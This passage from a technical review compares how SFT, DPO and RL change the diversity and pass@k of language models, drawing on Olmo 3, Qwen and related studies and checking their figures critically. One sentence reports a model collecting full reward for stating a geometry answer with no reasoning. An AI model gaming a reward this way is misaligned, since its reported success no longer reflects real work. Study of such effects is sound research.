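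### What SFT leaves for RL

RL that follows SFT can only reward methods that the SFT model still samples. As the previous section explained, RL tends to narrow these further, and a KL penalty at best preserves their relative odds. Dang and colleagues prove versions of both results for a simple case with several equally good answers and one bad one. RL doesn't restore variety that SFT removed in either result. When they continued training Qwen checkpoints with PPO on GSM8K, pass@1 improved further, but pass@k at larger k could still decline. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, an earlier version of the work, reports that self-improvement didn't restore pass@k either.

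Overconfidence also leaves RL with less to learn from. With eight rollouts per prompt, GRPO gets both right and wrong answers 99% of the time if the success rate is 50%, but only 8% of the time if it is 1% or 99%. SFT that pushes success rates towards these extremes makes most groups useless for training. This may be why, in Dang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO improved the last SFT checkpoint slowly. It did better starting from an earlier checkpoint with a high pass@4, and best starting from the averaged weights.

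SFT can damage a model in ways that don't affect its accuracy until it is trained further. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. Another was trained on the same problems equally often, but with a new solution each time. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After another epoch of SFT, on everyday instructions, the version trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at 95.0%.

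Sheikh trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and the damage appeared when the later stage continued training the same adapter. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the damage in this test. The later stage was SFT, so it is unknown whether RL would cause the same damage. Repetition also has benefits. Sheikh cites a study in which training many times on 400 examples worked better than training once on 51,200.

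What SFT suppresses can often be recovered. In Sheikh's experiments, five more updates on reasoning data restored nearly all of the accuracy lost in a harsher version of the later stage. Nguyen and colleagues recovered much of the lost pass@k without training by starting each answer with a token chosen at random from the eight most probable first tokens. For 8 to 32 samples, this worked better than raising the temperature. But ordinary RL rollouts don't include this step, so RL will rarely reward a solution that the SFT model almost never starts on its own.

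## SFT, preference training and RL compared in the same pipelines

To find which training stage narrowed a model's outputs, researchers need checkpoints saved after each stage. The Olmo 3 developers published theirs, and Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters, to trace where diversity disappears.

### Three lineages from one base model

Besides the base model, the 13 checkpoints belong to three lineages:

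- Think is the reasoning model. Its SFT stage used reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs followed, then RL with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts.
- Instruct answers without a reasoning trace. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT and used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three GPT models. DPO and RL followed.
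- RL-Zero applies RL directly to the base model. Its six versions have rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from code and mathematics to stories and contested questions. They removed the reasoning traces before scoring, so the scores measure only the final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

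| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The SFT figure for Instruct combines two rounds of SFT. The first, which Instruct shares with Think, cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second raised it to 62%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the second round raised the distance from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353. On two of the 15 tasks, the second round lowered diversity further. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, which fits the previous section's account that the training data determine the target. But the second round also changed the prompts and dropped the reasoning traces, so the wider range of sources may not be the only cause.

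DPO removed much more from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues explain that little was left to remove from Think by then. The preference data also differed, since Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

The average changes during RL are small, and GSM8K accounts for more than half of Instruct's average loss of diversity. DPO had raised Instruct's diversity on GSM8K by 21 points, and RL then lowered it by 37. Without GSM8K, Instruct's average loss during RL would be about 2 points. Think's gain is spread over summaries, code and instruction following. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL without a KL penalty allowed the model to produce answers again that the earlier stages had suppressed. But each stage had only one training run, so a change of 4 or 5 points could also be chance.

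Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) found in *I've Seen How This Goes* that diversity in OLMo 2 7B, an older model in the same family, fell at every stage from the base model through SFT and DPO to RL. They sampled ten answers to each of 300 open-ended prompts, at temperature 1 without top-p. They then gave a separate base model all but the last answer and measured how many bits per byte it needed to predict that one. The diversity score is this number multiplied by a coherence term, so that random text doesn't count as diverse. If the answers resemble each other, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict and the score is low. The score can also fall because each answer has become more predictable by itself, so the decline doesn't prove that the answers grew more alike.

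### How much RL-Zero changed

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but it was far less accurate than the other lineages. Its six versions solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On many tasks, RL-Zero may have stayed diverse because training changed it little.

Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that more specific rewards narrow a model's outputs more, but their evidence is thin. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and a version rewarded for code kept 88%. The 99% is an average that includes one code-reasoning task on which diversity doubled, and without that task it falls to about 93%. A second code version, which trained for longer, kept more diversity than the first. On the eight tasks outside mathematics, code and factual questions, it kept about 93%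 and the first kept about 83%.

The sampling settings also affect the baseline. The study sampled every model at the same low temperature, where the base model's diversity was 11% lower on average than at its recommended settings, and 32% lower on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. This lower baseline makes the losses from training look smaller, so it can't explain the 62% loss during SFT. But the 11% difference is larger than the average change during any RL stage.

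### More varied words, fewer meanings

Post-training often made answers more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. On story prompts, Think's score for variety in wording (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning (embedding distance) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16 samples (the Vendi score) fell from 6.9 to 2.6. But a judge model preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety, and the judge rated its stories about as good as the base model's.

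Part of the rise in EAD could come from the base model repeating itself within a story. Such loops are common at low temperatures, and they reduce the number of different phrases the model uses. The pattern also doesn't hold on GSM8K, where Think's EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32 and its embedding distance fell too.

Some of the largest losses of diversity were on contested questions. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, both Think and Instruct lost 78% of the base model's embedding diversity. Think's NLI score was 1.04, which means its answers contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's was 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different points of view or plain inconsistency.

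### Wrong answers removed or right answers narrowed

To separate distribution shaping from mode narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues use six tasks with automatic checkers. They compute the average distance between answers first over all 16 answers to a prompt, and then over only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. Distribution shaping lowers only the first score, while mode narrowing lowers both. They divide the fall in the second score by the fall in the first to get the share of the diversity loss that they call genuine narrowing.

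Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right, and the average distance is 0.10 between two right answers, 0.25 between two wrong ones and 0.20 between a right one and a wrong one. The first score, the average over all pairs, is then 0.19, and the second, the average over pairs of right answers, is 0.10. If training replaces the wrong answers with more right ones of the same kinds, the first score falls to 0.10 and the second doesn't change, so the share (the second score's fall divided by the first's) is zero. If the right answers also become more alike, with an average distance of 0.05, the first score falls by 0.14 and the second by 0.05, so the share is 36%.

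Karouzos and colleagues report that 83% of the loss is genuine narrowing on IFEval, 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Their scores for the final Instruct model give broadly similar shares:

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, right only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, right only | Narrowing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
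| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

MBPP is the exception. The paper's text gives its share as 38%, but the share calculated from the scores is 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The 38% may instead be the share lost with wrong answers.

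The low share on HumanEval is based on very little data. The base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems in 16 attempts each, so its score for right answers covers at most 23 problems, while Instruct's covers nearly all 164. The base model's accuracy was 1.6% on HumanEval and 24% on MBPP, which suggests that many of its HumanEval answers failed because of their format.

Comparing program structure instead gives different results for the two code tasks. The average distance between the syntax trees of correct HumanEval programs was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think. On MBPP, it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

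In the longer code run in RL-Zero, measuring all the answers together would miss a narrowing among the right ones. RL raised the model's HumanEval accuracy from 1.6% to 66.5%, and the distance between all its answers rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, while the distance between its right answers fell from 0.12 to 0.07. Here too, the base model's figure for right answers comes from few problems.

Another weakness of the mathematics scores is that a base model's answer includes its working, while Think's is only a short write-up, because the researchers removed the long reasoning trace that came before it. Two write-ups can look alike even if the model reached them by different methods. The narrowing share therefore includes changes in how models present a solution as well as changes in method.

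### What majority voting gains

Majority voting samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. With 16 samples on GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, RL-Zero's by 22–26 and Think's by 0.4. Think already solved 93% of the problems, so it could have gained at most 7 points.

A fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy. RL-Zero for mathematics and Think with its reasoning suppressed both solved about 49% of algebra problems. Voting added 15 percentage points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute RL-Zero's larger gain to its correct answers being about twice as diverse as Think's.

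That can't be the direct cause, because voting counts only final answers, so ten solutions that reach 12 by ten methods count the same as ten copies of one solution. The gain from voting depends on how often the model gets each problem right and whether its wrong answers agree. Voting makes a model almost perfect if it is right half the time on every problem and its wrong answers are all different, but adds nothing if it always solves half of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the rest. RL-Zero probably benefited because its errors were more scattered, which may well go together with more varied correct solutions.

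Voting reduces accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, it lowered every model's score, for example from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think, because the models' answers tended to share the same misconception.

### Suppressing the reasoning

The Think model's answers might be similar to one another because it reasons before it writes them. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each answer with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered without reasoning first. They conclude that this didn't restore diversity, and that the narrowing is therefore in the weights.

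Their results for mathematics support this. On GSM8K, the embedding distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, while accuracy fell by 18 points. Their results for summaries don't:

| Summarisation task | Base | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

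On the Reddit posts, suppressing Think's reasoning restored most of the lost diversity but made the summaries worse. A judge model preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from poor summaries, and without an automatic checker, that part can't be separated out as it was on the other tasks. Still, the claim that diversity never recovers is too strong.

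### Counting distinct solutions

In the Olmo 3 study, SFT caused the largest losses. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* by looking at whole reasoning traces. They compared four kinds of public model at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters: a Qwen2.5 base model, a version after RL, DeepSeek's distilled version, and a distilled version after further RL.

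Matsutani and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each problem from three sets of competition mathematics problems. They clustered the right and wrong solutions separately by similarity, then counted the clusters. They measured similarity with chrF, which scores how many short runs of characters two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlike a comparison of whole words, chrF treats "add" and "adding" as a near match. Each solution starts as its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity until no pair averages above 60.

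RL sharply reduced the number of wrong clusters, whether it started from the base model or the distilled one, and usually reduced the number of right clusters too. SFT increased the number of right clusters and kept many wrong ones. The same pattern appeared on HumanEval and in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a dataset with only one solution per problem. However, RL increased the number of right clusters for Llama-3.1-8B, and for the distilled 14-billion-parameter model it changed little on two of the three problem sets.

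These counts depend on how many right and wrong solutions there are to group. Suppose a problem has 50 kinds of right solution, and two models each produce all 50 with equal probability when they answer correctly. If one model gets 10 of its 256 samples right, those samples will include about 9 kinds. If the other gets 100 right, they will include about 43. Higher accuracy therefore adds right clusters and removes wrong ones even when the odds among right solutions and among wrong ones stay the same.

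A more accurate model produces more correct solutions to group, which can itself raise the number of clusters. This weakens the finding that SFT adds new solutions, since the distilled models were also more accurate. It strengthens the finding that RL narrows the range of correct solutions, because the models produced more correct solutions after RL and these still formed fewer clusters.

Matsutani and colleagues use the loss of correct clusters to explain why base models catch up on pass@k at large k. But as explained earlier, narrowing among the correct answers to a problem can't lower pass@k on that problem, so the explanation needs another step, such as the model losing a method that other problems require.

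Character overlap also doesn't show which method a solution uses. Two solutions that use the same method in different words can end up in separate clusters, and a long trace with several false starts may not resemble any other trace, even if it ends with the usual method.

### Reasoning as a graph

Matsutani and colleagues also looked at the individual steps within solutions. They split every solution into sentences, converted the sentences into vectors and sorted them into 2,000 clusters shared by all four models. Each cluster is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two nodes when a sentence from one directly follows a sentence from the other. Each solution is a path through the graph.

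For each model, they ranked the nodes by how often the solutions visited them. The frequency falls roughly exponentially with rank R:

$$X(R) \propto 10^{-\beta R}$$

A larger β means that a few kinds of step account for more of the reasoning. RL multiplied β by about 2.5, and SFT cut it to about a third. If the frequency in the base model fell tenfold every 500 ranks, it would fall tenfold every 200 ranks after RL and every 1,500 after SFT. The same pattern held for the number of edges at each node and for how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others.

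The base model's graph consisted of communities with few links between them. After RL, a few hubs connected to many other nodes, while after SFT the whole graph was well connected. Both methods increased the share of small loops, which Matsutani and colleagues interpret as backtracking and checking. RL mostly kept the starting model's set of steps, but SFT changed it considerably.

Solution length may explain part of the contrast. Distilled models write much longer solutions, which will reach more of the 2,000 nodes because they contain more sentences. The token limit was 16,000 for the distilled models but 4,096 for the two smaller base models and their RL versions, because those models can't handle longer texts. The graphs also combine right and wrong solutions, so RL could raise β simply by removing wrong solutions that used unusual steps.

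### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ mainly in the text they measure, since Matsutani and colleagues include the reasoning trace and Karouzos and colleagues delete it. A distilled model could try several approaches in its trace and then write up the result the same way every time, so it would count as diverse in the first study and narrow in the second. Scoring the traces and final answers of the same samples separately would test whether this explains the different results. Karouzos and colleagues leave the diversity of reasoning paths to future work.

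The baselines also differ. Olmo's base model already solved about half of the GSM8K and algebra problems, so it had many correct answers whose diversity SFT could reduce. On hard competition problems, a base model has few correct answers, so the number of correct clusters almost has to rise when accuracy improves. The teachers differ too. Olmo's traces came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the distilled Qwen models learned from DeepSeek's own data.

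The studies also seem to disagree about RL on a base model. It kept 93% of the diversity in one study but removed both correct and incorrect clusters in the other. This may be mostly because the amount of training differed. Most RL-Zero models were barely more accurate than their base model on the tasks Karouzos and colleagues tested, whereas the RL models in the other study had clearly improved.

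Neither study isolates the effect of the training method. Matsutani and colleagues compare models from different developers, who used different data and amounts of computation, and they acknowledge not controlling for the training data. Within Olmo 3, every stage has its own prompts and examples, and Think and Instruct share their first round of SFT. That shared start may be one reason the two lineages end with similar diversity (38% and 34%). Karouzos and colleagues suggest instead that the data determine how fast a model's outputs narrow but not how narrow they become.

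### Comparisons with matched prompts

Two papers from 2026 hold more of the pipeline fixed. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* varies the SFT data and keeps the SFT and GRPO recipes the same. It picks traces that are far apart so that the SFT examples cover more solution routes. The proposed explanation for the better generalization is that training on varied traces lets the model solve more problems by sampling, so GRPO can reinforce solutions that would otherwise never have appeared in its rollouts.

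*What pass@k Cannot Measure* instead keeps the prompts fixed and varies the method. Its main result for correct solutions, covered in an earlier section, is that their wording varied less after GRPO than after SFT on the model's own correct answers. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used the same 1,500 GSM8K problems, with eight rollouts per problem and 187 training steps. SFT kept only the shortest correct rollout for each problem, and GRPO had no KL penalty. Each method had three training runs, and all sampling was at temperature 1 without top-p, which avoids the problem of a low temperature.

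| Change from the starting model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Distinct final answers per problem (32 samples) | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, in points | −1.9 to −0.8 | +4.8 to +5.2 |

Every change went in the same direction in all three runs of each method. Adding a KL penalty to SFT made little difference. Much of the contrast in final answers between GRPO and SFT comes from their difference in accuracy. When the researchers took exactly four wrong answers per problem, 87% were distinct after GRPO and 90% after SFT.

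Differences in length explain little of the gap among correct solutions. GRPO's solutions were longer, which lowers the wording score, but the gap only shrank from 15% to 14% when the researchers cut all solutions to the same length. The gap is between the two trained models, so it doesn't show whether GRPO made the starting model's correct solutions less varied, SFT made them more varied, or both.

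The comparison is also only partly matched. SFT used one short, correct answer per problem, while GRPO used all eight rollouts, including the wrong ones. The result may also not hold for other models. The paper cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that GRPO raised the token entropy of two distilled models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

On the two hardest levels of MATH-500, GRPO beat SFT at k = 1 and k = 2 because SFT had made the model worse. The SFT model scored 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model at k = 1, 2 and 4, while the GRPO model's scores never differed significantly from the starting model's.

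## Does RL only reweight what the base model can already do?

Strictly speaking, all fine-tuning only reweights the base model's outputs, because the base model already gives every string of tokens some probability. The practical question is whether RL can make a model solve problems that its base model would almost never solve, even with hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of 2025 could not do this, and that the base model sets an upper bound on what they can achieve. Later studies dispute this conclusion more than the measurements behind it.

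### The evidence for a ceiling

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions, most of which other groups had released. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion parameters than for its RL-trained version. Base models overtook RL-trained ones in a similar way on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images, where RL started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

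They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
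| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. The later training helped little on new problems. Over the last 150 steps, test pass@1 rose 1.2 points and test pass@256 fell 2.7 points.

An RL-trained model could solve some new problems even if its pass@256 falls, so Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. In the manual check described earlier, the base model also had at least one sound solution for most of the rarely solved problems.

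They then tested whether the RL-trained model's solutions were new. For two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from each model and computed each answer's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model predicts a text well. The RL-trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most predictable answers.

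The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. Models trained with six different algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, had pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Raising the RL-trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy improved its pass@k slightly, but it remained below the base model's.

Distillation did better than RL. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. A likely reason is that the distilled model trained on solutions written by a much stronger model, while RL used only the model's own attempts.

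### Does the conclusion follow?

The first step of the argument is that if pass@k falls after RL, the model has gained no new solutions. The second is that if it has gained none, RL cannot take it beyond what the base model can already do. Each step needs its own support.

The fall itself is partly uncertain. Yang re-tested four of the models released from this study, and three showed no statistically supported crossing, as described earlier. In Yue and colleagues' own results, all six algorithms also gave a higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, and three of them did on the 821 test problems. The GRPO scores in that comparison match the 150-step checkpoint in the table, so the comparison probably describes an early stage of training. The fall on the test problems by step 450 is larger, at 5.2 points, but it comes from one run.

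Even a real fall in pass@k means only that the model lost more problems than it gained. If a base model solves 700 of 1,000 problems within 256 attempts, and after training it no longer solves 60 of these but solves 30 new ones, pass@256 drops by 3 points. The lists of solved problems show gains and losses separately, but they are short. The base model missed only seven AIME problems, so only those seven could show a gain. If RL had made one in ten previously unsolved problems solvable, there would still be a 48% chance of seeing no gain among the seven.

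The perplexity test has a similar weakness, because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. Compared with a token of probability 1, that token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 3% but makes the solution a million times less likely. An answer can therefore have ordinary perplexity under the base model and still contain a token that the base model would almost never sample.

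The weakest step in the argument is the conclusion that the base model sets a ceiling on what RL can achieve. A run that adds no new solutions shows only the limit of that run, with its particular problems, number of rollouts and length. Reweighting can also make a solution common even if the base model almost never produces it. Suppose a task needs 12 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes the task about 1.7 times in 100,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is about 0.4%. If RL on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the whole task 54% of the time.

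In this example, RL only made the base model's existing steps more reliable, yet a solution that the base model almost never produced became the usual one. The model learned no new steps, but it did gain a new ability if we count abilities by the tasks a model can solve. Pass@k would also show a new ability at any k that is practical to sample.

### Gains hidden by larger losses

Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the fall in pass@256 to what they call overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it continues to concentrate probability on the answers the model samples most. Pass@256 has much room to improve only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, so most updates go to problems where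 they can only lower it.

The estimate of 1/8 is crude. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of producing a success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. The argument therefore holds for most problems with an observed success, but not all.

To test the idea, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems from MATH, with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Averaged over OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and Minerva, the results were:

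| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points while pass@256 fell by 4.6, as expected if overtraining caused the decline. But pass@256 had already fallen by 4.5 points in the first five epochs, which produced almost all of the improvement in pass@1, so stopping early would have avoided only about half of the decline.

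By the end of the run, problems with seven or eight correct rollouts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16% at the start. The run used plain policy-gradient updates, which still change the model when all eight answers are right. GRPO doesn't update on such groups, so it wastes less training on problems the model already solves.

Yuan and colleagues then tracked individual problems. The base model failed 265 of 976 held-out problems in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of these at least once. At epoch 20 it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 problems that the base model had solved. In their view, the falling average had hidden real learning.

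Some of these changes are noise. If a problem's success rate stays the same and two batches of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to be in either batch. If they contain five successes, the chance that all five are in the later batch is about 3%. The table counts the correct answers in whichever batch had any.

| Change by epoch 20 | Problems | With at least 2 correct answers | With at least 5 |
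|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| No longer solved | 152 | 91 | 32 |

The evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for the gains. Only three newly solved problems reach five correct answers, although 11 of the 265 did so at at least one of the six checkpoints tested. A more direct control would draw another 256 answers from the unchanged base model and count how many of the 265 problems it solved. Without that count, the experiment gives good evidence for a few real gains and weak evidence for most of the rest.

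### Training only on unsolved problems

If updates on solved problems cause the losses, leaving out those updates should help. Yuan and colleagues trained one version only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two difficult benchmarks. Versions trained only on problems with more successes tended to lose pass@256, and the losses grew with the number of successes.

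This result shows that RL does not have to reduce coverage, but it is less clear whether the model learned new solutions. When every rollout fails, every reward is −1, so the updates only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. That probability moves to all the other answers, including right ones that the base model already gave occasionally. The base model could also already solve many of the "unsolved" problems if given more samples, because even on a problem with a pass@256 of 99%, all eight rollouts fail 87% of the time.

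Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a weight for each problem. They assume that every success rate p is equally likely beforehand, update this belief after seeing m successes in eight rollouts, and average the slope of pass@k over the result:

$$u(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[k(1-p)^{k-1}\right], \qquad p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(m+1,\; 9-m)$$

They set k to 16. The weight is then 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three, and training skips problems with four or more. The method also cuts the reward for right answers to 0.3. Pass@256 changed as follows:

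| Benchmark | Base model | Plain policy gradient | Gated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

On the three larger benchmarks, gating kept what the base model could do and added almost nothing. The gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. Single-sample accuracy was also somewhat lower with gating than with GRPO, for example 37.1% compared with 39.6% on OlympiadBench. All of these results come from one training run per method, at one model size and on one training set.

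*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that hard problems are poor training material. It trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on separate sets of easy, medium and hard problems. The hard problems, which the base model had failed to solve in eight attempts, helped least, and leaving them out gave better results than using the full dataset. Training on a single hard problem improved the model in some runs and badly damaged it in others. In one case, the model got the full reward for stating the answer to a geometry problem with no reasoning.

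The two studies use hard problems differently. With GRPO, a hard problem provides no training signal until the model samples a correct answer, which is often a lucky guess. Yuan and colleagues' method gets a training signal from the failed attempts themselves.

### Where the base model rarely succeeds

Zhou argues that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. On those it solves least often, GRPO seldom samples a correct answer to reinforce, while updates on other problems change the same network and can make correct answers even rarer. If the correct answers disappear before GRPO samples one, later training cannot bring them back.

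To test this, Zhou ran GRPO three times on Qwen2.5-7B and sorted 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on problems that the base model solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. A second method added a penalty to GRPO for diverging from the base model, but only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. This method raised pass@256 on the rarely solved problems by about 2 points. On a separate test set, its pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

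The mechanism is plausible, but the numbers need checking. Zhou reports an average of 201 problems lost across the whole set of 3,000, but 654 lost among the rarely solved problems, which are part of that set. On two benchmarks, the pass@1 and pass@256 scores of the base model and one of the three GRPO runs also match Yue and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, despite a different training set-up. Until someone explains these figures, the study adds little independent evidence about the size of the effect.

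### Giving RL something to reward

RL seems able to exceed the starting model's limits when training supplies a signal that a right-or-wrong reward lacks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming tasks that the starting model never solved. During a warm-up, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Afterwards, only programs that passed every test earned a reward. The model produced complete solutions less than 1% of the time after the warm-up, but this was enough for the second phase to build on. After a long flat stretch, the model's success rate jumped, and its pass@k ended nearly 100 percentage points above the starting model's.

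Easier tasks can have the same effect. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) trained a model to search branching graphs. The model got no rewards at first on the hardest version of the task, but when training mixed in three easier versions, it learned all four. The suggested reason is that skills such as backtracking from a dead end transfer from the easy graphs to the hard ones. As in the 12-step example, the easy tasks make each step reliable enough for the whole search to succeed occasionally.

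How much RL adds depends on what the model already knows. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, controlled the training data at each stage. RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the RL problems were neither too easy nor too hard. We would therefore expect RL to add little on public mathematics benchmarks, which pretraining covers well.

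*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested RL on a task that required a model to combine information in the prompt with facts it had memorised. When SFT had taught the component skills, RL taught the model to combine them, and the RL model kept its lead over the SFT model up to k = 512. When SFT had instead taught the combined task directly, the SFT model caught up by k = 32, so RL had mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

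A teacher can also supply the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times, which identified the problems it solved rarely or never. They then briefly trained the model with SFT on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher, followed by GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

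Average pass@256 across three mathematics benchmarks rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Across all five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting model failed a problem on all 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

These gains can't be credited to RL alone, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Cai and colleagues report no model that received only the solutions, so we can't tell how much the GRPO stage added. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. If many of its answers were cut off or in the wrong format, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish and state an answer. On AIME 2025, ordinary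 RL raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did.

Longer training might also expand the range of problems a model can solve. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) studied prolonged RL. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it found that this range kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike the training problems, but plateaued on others. Length alone is not enough, since in Yuan and colleagues' run, repeating the same 7,500 problems for 20 epochs mostly did harm.

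### Looking inside the model

If RL only changes how often a model uses what it knows, its internal processing of a problem might stay the same. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in this processing across 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, saved every 200 steps during RL. Pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% at the first checkpoint to 61.3% at the last.

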